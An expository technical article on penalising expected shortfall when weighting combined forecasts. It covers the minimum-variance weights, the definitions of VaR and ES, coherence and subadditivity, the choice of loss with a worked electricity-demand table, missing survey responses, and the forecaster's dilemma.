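# Expected shortfall as a penalty on large errors when weighting forecasts

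## What expected shortfall measures and how forecasts are combined

Forecast combination means taking several forecasts of the same quantity and averaging them, usually with weights, into a single forecast. Expected shortfall (ES) is a statistic from financial risk management: the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The two meet when a forecaster chooses the weights. The common practice is to look for weights that would have kept the average loss small in the past. A forecaster who also worries about rare, very large misses can add a tail penalty and look for the weights that minimise

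$$\text{average loss} + \lambda \times \text{ES of the losses},$$

where $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty, is zero or positive. An electricity company, for instance, may cope easily with small daily errors in its demand forecast and still pay dearly for the two days a year when the forecast is far off.

Averaging forecasts is the older of the two ideas. Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at a 1906 ox-weighing competition was very close to the true weight, a story retold at the start of *Forecast combinations*, a review of the field by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022). Bates and Granger (1969) began the theory in *The Combination of Forecasts*. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the result could have a lower mean-square error than either set. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, cites an earlier example by Barnard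 (1963), in which a simple average of two forecasts was more accurate than either, but credits Bates and Granger with the first general analysis.

ES came out of banking some thirty years later. At the time, banks measured risk by value at risk (VaR), the threshold at which the worst few per cent of losses begin. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a risk measure should have, one of which VaR lacks. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, wrote that risk managers then reached an impasse because no practical measure had all four, and proposed ES as the solution.

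### Errors, losses and weights

Let $y_t$ be the value of a quantity in period $t$, and let $f_{i,t}$ be the $i$-th of $N$ forecasts of it. The error is $e_{i,t} = y_t - f_{i,t}$, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. A loss measures how bad the forecast was in that period, and larger losses are worse. The usual choices are the absolute error $|e|$ and the squared error $e^2$. The combination weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ are the shares of the individual forecasts in the combined forecast, and they sum to one unless stated otherwise.

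That last condition does more work than it seems to. If the weights sum to one, then $y_t$ equals $\sum_i w_i y_t$, and the error of the combined forecast is

$$e_{c,t} = y_t - \sum_i w_i f_{i,t} = \sum_i w_i (y_t - f_{i,t}) = \sum_i w_i e_{i,t}.$$

When the weights sum to one, the combined error is the weighted sum of the individual errors. If they summed to 0.9, the error would also include a tenth of $y_t$. A portfolio's return is likewise the weighted sum of the returns on its assets, which is why much of portfolio theory also applies to forecasts, including its central point that a mediocre asset can be worth including if it does badly at different times from the others.

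The analogy is limited because investors like high returns and dislike low ones, whereas a forecaster dislikes errors in both directions, so errors must be converted into losses before there is a bad tail to measure. Also, the loss of a combination is not the weighted average of the individual losses. Suppose a model misses inflation by +2 points and a survey misses it by −1, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted average of the absolute errors is 1.6, but the combined error is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. For any convex loss, including absolute and squared error, the combination's loss in a given period never exceeds the weighted average of the individual losses, as long as no weight is negative.

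Combining forecasts reduces error most when their errors have opposite signs. Wang and colleagues observe that this is rare in practice, because forecasters tend to apply similar methods to overlapping data. This is why heterogeneous forecasts, which come from different kinds of sources such as models, surveys and market prices, are appealing.

### The minimum-variance weights

Bates and Granger asked which weights make the variance of the combined error as small as possible. Take two unbiased forecasts whose errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, and give the first a weight of $w$ and the second $1-w$. The combined error has variance

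$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Let $\sigma_1 = 2$, $\sigma_2 = 3$ and $\rho = 0.25$. The covariance $\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$ is 1.5, so $w^* = (9 - 1.5)/(4 + 9 - 3) = 0.75$. Giving the worse forecast the remaining weight of 0.25 produces a combined variance of 3.375, compared with 4 for the better forecast alone and 9 for the worse one. Equal weights would give a variance of 4, no improvement on the better forecast.

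The best weight depends on the correlation between the forecast errors as well as on the quality of each forecast. If $\rho$ rises to 2/3 in the same example, $w^*$ becomes 1, because the second forecast then amounts to the first plus unrelated noise and adds nothing. At $\rho = 0.8$, the formula puts about 1.24 on the first forecast and −0.24 on the second. Wallis states the general result for two forecasts, which is that the best combination beats both unless one of them is the optimal forecast, in which case the other gets a weight of zero.

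For $N$ forecasts the weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1} / (\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1})$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the errors and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Forecasters don't know $\Sigma$, so they estimate it from past errors, and the estimated weights often fail to beat the simple average.

Averaging forecasts does not remove errors that the forecasters share. Wallis works through a case in which every forecaster sees one public signal and one private signal, and weights the two correctly. If all the signals are equally noisy, with an error variance of 1, each forecaster has a mean-square error of 0.5. The simple average of ten such forecasts has a mean-square error of 0.275, and adding more forecasters cannot bring it below 0.25, because every forecast contains the error in the public signal. Someone who saw all eleven signals could reach 0.09. Shared errors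 also matter in the tail, because a shock that makes every forecast miss badly in the same direction will make any weighted average of them miss badly too.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The tail level $\beta$ is the share of periods left out of the tail, so at $\beta = 0.95$ the tail is the worst 5% of losses. VaR is the $\beta$-quantile of the losses, the smallest number $z$ such that at least a share $\beta$ of the losses are no larger than $z$. ES is the average loss within the worst $1-\beta$ share of cases. Acerbi and Tasche describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases and ES as the expected loss in them.

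When losses vary continuously, ES is the mean of all losses at or above VaR. For losses that come in lumps this can go wrong, as several periods may sit exactly at the threshold and the group "at or above VaR" may then hold more than $1-\beta$ of the cases. A definition that always works is the average of the quantiles beyond $\beta$,

$$\text{ES}_\beta = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 \text{VaR}_u \, du,$$

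which is the formula in Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, rewritten for losses that count as positive.

A record of past losses is always lumpy, so the sample version needs the same care. Sort the $T$ losses from largest to smallest, $L_{(1)} \ge L_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge L_{(T)}$. Let $k = T(1-\beta)$ be the number of periods in the tail and $m$ the whole part of $k$. Then

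$$\widehat{\text{ES}}_\beta = \frac{1}{k}\left[L_{(1)} + \dots + L_{(m)} + (k-m)\,L_{(m+1)}\right], \qquad \widehat{\text{VaR}}_\beta = L_{(m+1)}.$$

If $k$ is a whole number, the last term in the bracket is zero and ES is the plain average of the $k$ worst losses. Otherwise, that term adds the next largest loss multiplied by the fractional part of $k$. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give an example with six equally likely losses and $\beta = 7/12$. The tail contains two and a half losses, so ES is two fifths of the largest loss plus two fifths of the second largest and one fifth of the third.

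As a fuller example, take these absolute errors from twenty periods, already sorted:

6.0, 3.5, 2.0, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1.

The mean loss is 1.2. At $\beta = 0.90$ the tail holds two periods, so ES is (6.0 + 3.5)/2 = 4.75, and VaR is the third-largest loss, 2.0. At $\beta = 0.875$ the tail holds two and a half periods, so ES is (6.0 + 3.5 + 0.5 × 2.0)/2.5 = 4.2.

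| Tail level $\beta$ | Periods in the tail, $T(1-\beta)$ | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.4 | 3.28 |
| 0.875 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.20 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.75 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 3.5 | 6.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.00 |

In the bottom rows, where the tail holds one period or less, ES is just the largest loss on record, however the formula is written.

The table also does not show that VaR jumps at $\beta = 0.90$. At exactly 0.90, any number from 2.0 up to 3.5 has 90% of the losses at or below it, and 2.0 is the conventional choice. Just above 0.90, VaR is 3.5, while ES hardly moves from 4.75. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, attribute this smoothness to the fractional term, which they describe as splitting the "atom" of probability at the threshold. The shortcuts people use instead lack this smoothness. At $\beta = 0.875$, the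 mean of all losses at or above VaR is 3.83 and the mean of those strictly above it is 4.75, while the true ES is 4.2.

### Signs and names

Much of the difficulty in using ES comes from notation. Forecasters, like Sarykalin and colleagues, count a loss $L$ as positive and quote a high level $\beta$, such as 0.95. Acerbi and Tasche work with a profit $X$, for which bad outcomes are low values, and quote the size of the tail, $\alpha = 0.05$, so their ES has a minus sign in front. The two conventions are related by $X = -L$ and $\alpha = 1-\beta$. The tutorial by Sarykalin and colleagues defines everything for positive losses but then gives one integral formula for ES in the opposite convention. Anyone who programs that formula as it stands, with a level of 0.95, will average the smallest 95% of losses. A quick check on any software is whether ES is at least as large as VaR and rises as the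 tail gets smaller.

Expected shortfall (ES) is most commonly called conditional value at risk (CVaR), and Acerbi and Tasche prove that the two are the same. It is also called average value at risk or superquantile. Other names are ambiguous. Rockafellar and Uryasev list "mean excess loss", "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" as other names for CVaR in the abstract of *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, but they distinguish the three in a later paper. There, mean shortfall is the average of losses strictly above VaR, tail VaR is the average of losses at or above VaR, and mean excess loss is the average amount by which losses exceed VaR. For continuous losses, only mean excess loss differs from ES, but with twenty periods of data all three can differ from it.

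### What the variance and VaR miss

In an example with 100 periods, a steady forecast is off by 1 in every period, half the time too high and half the time too low. An erratic forecast is exactly right in 96 periods and off by 5 in the other four, twice in each direction. Both have an error variance of 1. At $\beta = 0.95$, the VaR of the absolute errors is 1 for the steady forecast. For the erratic forecast it is 0, the same as for a perfect forecast, because 96 of the 100 errors are zero. ES at the same level is 1 for the steady forecast and (4 × 5 + 0)/5 = 4 for the erratic one.

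The variance fails here because it pools all the periods, so 96 perfect ones can offset four bad ones. VaR also fails, because it is only a threshold and doesn't change when the losses beyond it grow. At $\beta = 0.90$, doubling the largest of the twenty losses from 6.0 to 12.0 leaves VaR at 2.0 but raises ES from 4.75 to 7.75.

Whether ES's sensitivity to the largest losses is useful depends on the data, because ES responds to the largest recorded loss even if it was a fluke. Sarykalin and colleagues, who generally favour ES, concede that VaR estimates are statistically more stable and that VaR may do better on new data when the tail is modelled poorly.

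ES adds nothing to the variance when the individual forecast errors are jointly normal with mean zero. Every weighted sum of the errors is then also normal with mean zero, and the ES of its absolute value at $\beta = 0.95$ is about 2.34 times its standard deviation, whatever the weights. The weights that minimise the variance therefore also minimise ES, and a tail penalty of any strength does not change them. Rockafellar and Uryasev note a similar result for normally distributed losses, where it makes no difference whether one works with ES, VaR or the variance. The penalty can change the weights only when the errors do not meet this condition, for instance because one source has fatter tails than another, or because two sources that are usually unrelated fail together in a crisis.

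### Coherence, and why subadditivity matters

Artzner and colleagues call a risk measure coherent if it has the following four properties, stated with losses counted as positive.

- Monotonicity: if one loss is never larger than another, its risk is not larger either.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every loss adds that amount to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
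- Subadditivity: the risk of a sum of losses is at most the sum of their risks.

A measure that looks sensible can fail even the first of these. Sarykalin and colleagues point out that the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not monotonic. Suppose one forecast has a loss of 1 in every period and another has a loss of 1 in half the periods and 0 in the rest. The second is never worse, but its mean plus two standard deviations is 1.5, against 1 for the first, because the periods with no loss raise its standard deviation. The mean plus two times ES ranks them correctly, with 2.5 for the second and 3 for the first.

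Subadditivity is the property that VaR lacks, so the VaR of two holdings together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two risky bonds that never default together. Suppose each bond loses 100 on default, each defaults with probability 4%, and the tail is the worst 5% of outcomes. Each bond has a VaR of 0 because its default probability is below 5%. A holder of both has an 8% chance of losing 100, so VaR for the pair is 100. ES is 100 × 0.04/0.05 = 80 for each bond and 100 for the pair, which is below the sum of 160.

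VaR can also discourage diversification when the holdings are forecasts. Suppose forecast A is off by 10 in four periods out of 100, forecast B is off by 10 in four other periods, and both are exact the rest of the time. Their simple average is off by 5 in eight periods. At $\beta = 0.95$, VaR of the absolute error is 0 for each forecast and 5 for the average, so anyone choosing weights to minimize VaR would put all the weight on one forecast. ES is 8 for each forecast and 5 for the average, so ES favors averaging here. If both forecasts had been off by 10 in the same four periods and in the same direction, the average would also have had an ES of 8.

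We can use a sample to see why ES always passes. If we add two series of losses period by period and pick the $k$ periods with the largest totals, each series' losses over those periods add up to at most the sum of its own $k$ largest losses. The $k$ largest totals therefore add up to at most the sum of the two separate tails.

For a combined forecast the properties work together. With non-negative weights and a convex loss, the combination's loss in every period is at most the weighted average of the individual losses. Monotonicity, subadditivity and homogeneity then give

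$$\text{ES}(\text{loss of the combination}) \le \sum_i w_i \, \text{ES}(\text{loss of forecast } i).$$

A combination's expected shortfall can therefore be worse than that of its best member, but never worse than that of its worst member.

Acerbi and Tasche reserve the term "risk measure" for measures that are coherent. Weighting forecasts does not require full coherence. One of its conditions, translation invariance, was meant for sums of money, and it is hard to say what adding a constant to a squared error would mean. The important property here is convexity, which follows from subadditivity and homogeneity together. With convexity, a search for the best weights cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

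### Two uses of ES that are easy to confuse

ES has two roles in the forecasting literature. In one, as a tail penalty, it describes how the forecasts themselves have performed. The forecasts may be of inflation, rainfall or hospital admissions. Once the outcome for each period is known, the loss can be calculated, and ES summarises the worst of these losses.

In the other role, ES is itself the quantity to be forecast. For example, a bank might take a weighted combination of several models' forecasts of the ES of tomorrow's return on its trading book. This ES describes the tail of market returns rather than of forecast errors, so a model could forecast it accurately in a volatile year or badly in a calm one. Such forecasts are also harder to check, because tomorrow's single return doesn't reveal the ES of the distribution it came from, so the usual methods score ES forecasts jointly with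 VaR forecasts. The two roles can occur together when someone combines several forecasts of a portfolio's ES and penalises the combination for its worst scores.

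## Choosing the loss whose tail is penalised

The same tail penalty on the same forecasts can pick out quite different bad periods, depending on how one measures the loss. The table below follows an electricity company's demand forecast over eight days. It also shows the absolute errors of a benchmark, such as the company's previous model, and the probability that the company gave to demand above 105. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if demand exceeded 105 and 0 if not. A surplus costs the company 1 per unit and a shortage costs 3, except on day 7, when a power station failure raised the cost of a shortage to 10 per unit.

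| Day | Demand | Forecast | Error | Benchmark's absolute error | Probability of demand above 105 | Brier score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98 | +2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 6 |
| 2 | 104 | 95 | +9 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 27 |
| 3 | 96 | 108 | −12 | 11 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 12 |
| 4 | 120 | 110 | +10 | 14 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 30 |
| 5 | 99 | 101 | −2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 6 | 90 | 97 | −7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 7 |
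| 7 | 107 | 101 | +6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 60 |
| 8 | 101 | 100 | +1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 3 |

At $\beta = 0.75$ the tail is the worst two days.

| Loss | Worst two days | ES |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error, shortages only | 4 and 2 | 9.5 |
| Signed error, surpluses only | 3 and 6 | 9.5 |
| Absolute error | 3 and 4 | 11 |
| Squared error | 3 and 4 | 122 |
| Absolute error minus the benchmark's | 6 and 7 | 5.5 |
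| Brier score | 7 and 3 | 0.565 |
| Cost | 7 and 4 | 45 |

Only days 1, 5 and 8 stay out of every tail.

### What speaks for each loss

Signed error suits a user who is harmed only by errors in one direction, but it can introduce bias. Adding 5 to every forecast lowers the ES of $e$ by 5, so the weights shift towards the source with the highest forecasts. It is safer to use signed error only in the tail term and keep absolute or squared error in the average.

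Absolute and squared error always agree on which periods of a single forecast are the worst, but they can disagree about which forecast has the worse tail. The company's two largest misses are 12 and 10, and a rival's are 16 and 5. The rival has the lower ES in absolute error (10.5 against 11) but the higher ES in squared error (140.5 against 122). Squared error makes sense if one miss of 16 does more harm than two of 11. But it makes the tail harder to estimate, since squared errors from a fat-tailed distribution can have infinite variance.

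The Brier score is for probabilities of events. It takes into account which side of the threshold the outcome fell on but not the size of the miss, so day 2, with an error of 9, gets one of the best scores in the table. Because the score cannot exceed 1, no single period can dominate the tail. But the ES of Brier scores is lowest for forecasters who avoid confident forecasts, so penalising it pulls probabilities towards 0.5.

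The loss differential is the benchmark's loss minus the forecast's, so the quantity to penalise is its negative. Penalising it suits a user who already has a forecast and will have to answer for replacing it. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) had a similar goal in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*. They combined a forecaster they could not retrain with two correctors, and wanted the result never to be much worse than the original. Over 28 pairings of datasets and models, the worst deterioration was 0.15% and the largest gain 11.5%, although these figures compare average losses, not tails. The drawback is that large errors go unpenalised when the benchmark makes them too. Day 4 in the table counts as a success because the benchmark was off by 14, even though the company still ran short by 10.

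The money cost of the decision is in principle the right loss, and Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends a metric that reflects it. Cost depends on more than the error, as day 7 shows, so someone has to record prices and decisions as well as forecasts. Where that is impractical, an asymmetric linear loss is a reasonable stand-in. It charges $\tau$ per unit of shortage and $1-\tau$ per unit of surplus, so $\tau = 0.75$ gives the company's usual ratio of three to one, and the best forecast is then the 75% quantile of demand, not the mean. This loss already has a tail built in. If one may add any constant $c$ to the forecast, the lowest average loss is

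$$\min_c \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \rho_\tau(e_t - c) = (1-\tau)\left[\text{ES}_\tau(e) - \bar e\,\right],$$

where $\rho_\tau$ is the asymmetric loss and $\bar e$ the mean error. *An Operator Splitting Method for Large-Scale CVaR-Constrained Quadratic Programs* (2025) uses this identity to turn quantile regression into an ES problem. A company that minimises such a cost on average is therefore already minimising the ES of its signed errors, apart from a shift, and may not need a separate penalty.

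The tail of a loss can be uninformative when the metric is a success rate. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) fits weights for revenue forecasts to the success rates that analysts use. If a loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, then at $\beta = 0.95$ every forecaster who fails at least 5% of the time has an ES of exactly 1, so ES cannot distinguish between them.

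It is unclear whether tailoring the loss helps. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which weights fitted to a score for the region of interest did better in volatile periods than weights fitted to a general score, and another in which fitting weights to a particular score did not always improve accuracy.

### Putting different forecasts on a common footing

Computing the errors of a combination requires an error from every source in every period, and all of these errors must refer to the same thing. Heterogeneous forecasts rarely meet both conditions.

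Differences of scale matter only when one set of weights serves several targets. If a forecaster pools errors in inflation, usually below one point, with errors in monthly job creation, often in the tens of thousands, the jobs errors will fill the whole tail. The usual fix is to divide each target's losses by the benchmark's average loss on that target over the estimation window. Dividing by the benchmark's loss in each period is a mistake, because an ordinary miss then looks enormous whenever the benchmark is nearly right. In the table above, the ratio of absolute errors is 7 on day 6 but only 1.1 on day 3, the day of the largest miss. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) uses a relative skill score, which is the geometric mean of the ratios of a model's average score to each rival's, on the targets that both forecast. This is a fair way to rank forecasters, but it compares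 averages and so leaves no losses for individual periods from which to compute ES.

Missing rounds are more troublesome. More than 130 forecasters have taken part in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, and *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half do not take part regularly. Those who respond less often tend to have larger errors, so participation is not random. A forecaster who skips the survey during a crisis also has no errors from that period on record. Skipping the rounds with the two largest of the twenty errors listed in the previous section would lower a forecaster's ES at $\beta = 0.90$ from 4.75 to 1.82.

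The simplest remedy is to keep only the periods in which everyone responded, though few may remain. In the forecasting-tournament data used in *Partial Information Framework* (2015), about 42% of the values were missing even among the hundred most active forecasters. Another remedy is to fill the gaps. *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (2021) replaces each missing response in the European survey with the average of the others for that quarter. This spreads the missing forecaster's weight evenly over the others, whereas dropping the forecaster and rescaling the weights spreads it in proportion to the others' weights. Filling in at least gives the missing forecaster a loss in the crisis quarter, but it is the loss of the others' average, so the forecaster will seem to fail exactly when the others do. Johnson and colleagues warn that both methods can make the combined uncertainty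 and tail risk jump merely because the panel changed. They instead treat a missing forecast as unknown and infer it from the available forecasts, using the past relations between forecasters. In their tests this was more accurate than equal weights, especially when turnover was high.

Point and probability forecasts can each be converted into the other. To reduce a distribution to a point, one takes the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error, because the loss must match the quantity forecast (Gneiting 2009, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*). A survey that reports medians will look biased under squared error if the quantity is skewed. In the other direction, one can treat a point forecast as a distribution with all its mass in one place and score everything by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds.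 For a point forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error. This puts point forecasters at a disadvantage. A point forecast that misses by 2 scores 2, while a normal distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 2 scores 1.2. Unless the user would treat the point as certain, it is fairer to spread the point forecast out first, using the source's own past errors.

Timing is easy to overlook. *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* notes that the survey's "one-year-ahead" growth forecasts actually look six to eight months ahead. A market price from this morning has an advantage over a survey from last month, especially when news is moving fast, so a source can have a bad tail because of its publication date alone. It is sensible to fix the moment when the combination has to be ready and use each source's latest forecast before then. The survey's staleness should count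 against it if it will always be a month old at that moment, but not if it was late only in the historical file. The information behind a forecast can matter as much as its date. In *ForecastGym* (2026), by Tao, Li and Fan, language models forecast prediction-market questions from recorded search results, and changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the differences between the models.

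Finally, the recorded outcomes may be revised. Kim and colleagues tested their method on electricity demand in seven European zones, where a provisional figure comes out first and a settled one months later. When they learned from provisional figures, the combination improved on the original forecast in only four zones, measured against the settled figures. Learning from settled figures restored the gain in all seven, even with a delay of thirty days. The errors computed from provisional figures share a bias, and no set of non-negative weights summing to one can remove it.

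### Scoring each forecaster or scoring the combination

Once the losses are comparable, one can use ES in two ways. The first is to compute it for each forecaster separately and give less weight to those with bad tails, for example in proportion to 1/ES. The second is to compute the combination's losses for each candidate set of weights and penalise their ES. The inequality in the previous section links the two approaches. For a convex loss and non-negative weights that sum to one, the combination's ES is at most the weighted average of the individual ES values.

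To prove it, let $\ell$ be the loss function and $L_{i,t} = \ell(e_{i,t})$ the loss of forecast $i$ in period $t$. Convexity of the loss gives, in every period,

$$\ell\Big(\sum_i w_i e_{i,t}\Big) \le \sum_i w_i L_{i,t}.$$

Then

$$\text{ES}\Big(\ell\big(\textstyle\sum_i w_i e_i\big)\Big) \;\le\; \text{ES}\Big(\sum_i w_i L_i\Big) \;\le\; \sum_i \text{ES}(w_i L_i) \;=\; \sum_i w_i\,\text{ES}(L_i).$$

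The first step uses monotonicity, the second subadditivity and the third positive homogeneity. *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2026) lists convexity of the risk measure as a separate axiom, which combines the last two steps into one.

Subadditivity is the only step that is difficult to prove, and the previous section proved it for a tail of whole periods. Embrechts and Wang (2015), in *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall*, extend the argument to other tails by repeating periods. For a tail of two and a half periods, they include every period twice and take five of the copies.

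The inequality holds for squared and absolute error, the asymmetric linear loss, and the Brier score and CRPS when one averages the probabilities themselves. It also holds for losses measured against a fixed benchmark, since subtracting the benchmark's loss leaves the function convex. The weights must be non-negative. For example, with weights of 2 and −1, errors of +3 and −3 combine into an error of 9.

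It also needs the exact definition of ES. Acerbi and Tasche warn that coherence can fail under careless definitions when the loss distribution has jumps. The two forecasts discussed earlier are each off by 10 in four periods out of 100, never in the same period, and are otherwise exact. If we compute "ES" at $\beta = 0.95$ as the mean of all losses at or above VaR, each forecast gets 0.4, because its VaR is zero and we average all 100 losses. The simple average of the two forecasts has a VaR of 5 and gets 5, more than twelve times the supposed upper limit of 0.4. The correct ES, as before, is 8 for each forecast and 5 for their average.

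The two sides of the inequality can differ widely, and scores for individual forecasters cannot show this. Suppose three sources forecast the same quantity for twenty periods and are always too low. A model misses by 6 in periods 1 and 2, a market price by 7 in the same two periods, and a survey by 9 in periods 3 and 4. All other errors are 1. At $\beta = 0.90$ the tail contains two periods, so the ES of the absolute errors is 6 for the model, 7 for the market and 9 for the survey.

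Weights in proportion to 1/ES are about 0.40 for the model, 0.34 for the market and 0.26 for the survey, and the combination has an ES of 5.02. The market should get no weight, however, because it is never better than the model and has its large errors in the same periods. If the survey has weight $w$ and the model the rest, the combined error is $6 - 5w$ in periods 1 and 2 and $1 + 8w$ in periods 3 and 4. The larger of the two is smallest at $w = 5/13$, where the ES is 4.08. The survey gets 38% of the weight despite having the worst tail, because its error is small when the model's is large.

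*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a forecasting system based on language models on 1,610 prediction-market questions. The system was less accurate on average than the market consensus, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the consensus alone. The study did not measure tails.

The ES of the combination is a better target for choosing weights than individual scores. Individual scores can still reveal a faulty source or a data error, and they are the only scores available when two forecasters have hardly any periods in common.

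### The forecaster's dilemma

Checking only how each forecaster did in past disasters is a poor substitute for penalising the tail of a loss. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this check rewards forecasters for predicting disaster all the time.

In their simulation, the outcome is a predictable part plus noise, and the noise makes up two thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part. The "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Very high outcomes usually include a lot of upward noise, so good forecasts look too low in hindsight. When the outcome was 2, for example, the perfect forecast averaged only 0.67. Tichy gives a supermarket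 example. Every product that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so all of them look over-forecast, however good the forecasts were.

The problem also turns up in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The best model over all quarters did worse than a plain autoregression when they looked only at the quarters with the weakest growth. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models implausibly seemed better at forecasting a year ahead than the current quarter.

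Tichy advises grouping cases by forecast instead. If the forecasts are sound, products forecast to sell ten units should sell ten on average. This works as a check on honest forecasts, but competing forecasters can exploit it. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two systems only when at least one of them forecasts 20 mm of rain or more. A forecaster whose system predicts slightly less than 20 mm can then report exactly 20 so that the comparison includes a case where they expect to beat the other system.

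ES selects periods by their loss, which removes the crudest form of the dilemma. False alarms also produce large losses, so the extremist's ordinary days now enter the tail. At $\beta = 0.95$, the ES of the absolute errors in the simulation is 1.91 for the perfect forecaster and 4.18 for the extremist. In *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, Goulet Coulombe (2026) treats loss differentials as investment returns and likewise argues that using all of them avoids the dilemma.

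Some distortion remains, however. Malandii and Uryasev (2022), in *Support Vector Regression*, show which forecast minimises the ES of absolute error: the midpoint between two symmetric quantiles, at $\beta = 0.95$ those at 2.5% and 97.5%. For a symmetric distribution this is also the median and no harm is done. For a skewed one it can be far from anything a sensible forecaster would say. Suppose a valley gets 100 mm of rain in 3% of periods and none in the rest, and nobody can tell which periods will be wet. The median is 0 and the mean is 3. For a constant forecast of $x$ mm, up to 50, the worst 5% of losses consist of all the wet periods and some dry ones, so

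$$\text{ES} = \frac{3(100-x) + 2x}{5} = 60 - 0.2x.$$

For forecasts above 50 mm, the larger errors occur in the dry periods, and ES rises again. The forecaster with the lowest ES is therefore one who predicts 50 mm every time, much like the extremist.

The average loss limits this distortion. The mean absolute error here is $3 + 0.94x$, so the best constant forecast stays at 0 as long as $\lambda$ is below 4.7 and then jumps to 50. Squared error limits the distortion less, and the best forecast rises from 3 with no penalty to 31.5 at $\lambda = 1$. The distortion is therefore worst when the quantity is skewed and hard to predict, the loss is squared and the penalty is strong. It is smaller when forecasters can partly foresee the wet periods.

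A user who cares about a particular range of outcomes, rather than about large misses as such, has a better option than ES. Taggart splits the squared error into parts for different ranges, so that an honest mean forecast is still the best strategy for each part. For the range above 105 in the demand table, his formula counts all 100 of day 4's squared error, 4 of the 36 on day 7 and none of the 81 on day 2. It also counts 63 of the 144 on day 3, when the forecast was 108 but demand was only 96. Scoring only the days when demand exceeded 105 would have left out that false alarm.

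## Writing the tail penalty into the weighting problem

With a loss chosen, finding the weights is an optimisation problem. Let $L_t(w)$ be the combination's loss in period $t$ under the weights $w$. For squared error, $L_t(w) = \left(\sum_i w_i e_{i,t}\right)^2$. The penalised criterion is

$$\min_w \;\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(w) \;+\; \lambda\,\text{ES}_\beta\big(L_1(w),\dots,L_T(w)\big) \qquad \text{with } \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

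usually with the further condition that no weight is negative.

The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much extra average loss a forecaster accepts to reduce ES. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the forecaster accepts up to 0.1 more average loss for each unit by which ES falls. If both terms use the same loss, $\lambda$ has no units, and the same value gives the same weights whether demand is in megawatts or kilowatts. But if the average uses squared error and the tail uses absolute error, moving from megawatts to kilowatts multiplies the average by a million and ES by only a thousand, so $\lambda$ has to be a thousand times larger to give the same weights.

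Some software expects the form $(1-\varepsilon) \times \text{average} + \varepsilon \times \text{ES}$, which gives the same weights when $\varepsilon = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This form also shows that adding the penalty preserves coherence. The average, like ES, is a coherent risk measure, and Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, notes that a weighted average of coherent measures is coherent.

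Choosing the weights is difficult because the tail periods change with them. With two forecasts, one can try a hundred values of $w$, sort the losses for each, and pick the best value. But ten forecasts have too many combinations of weights to try, so one needs a formula for ES that doesn't require sorting.

### Expected shortfall as a minimum

Rockafellar and Uryasev found such a formula. For any threshold $c$, define

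$$F(w,c) = c + \frac{1}{T(1-\beta)}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[L_t(w)-c\big]_+ ,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. This is the threshold plus the average excess over it, divided by $1-\beta$. Their result is that ES is the smallest value of $F$ over all $c$.

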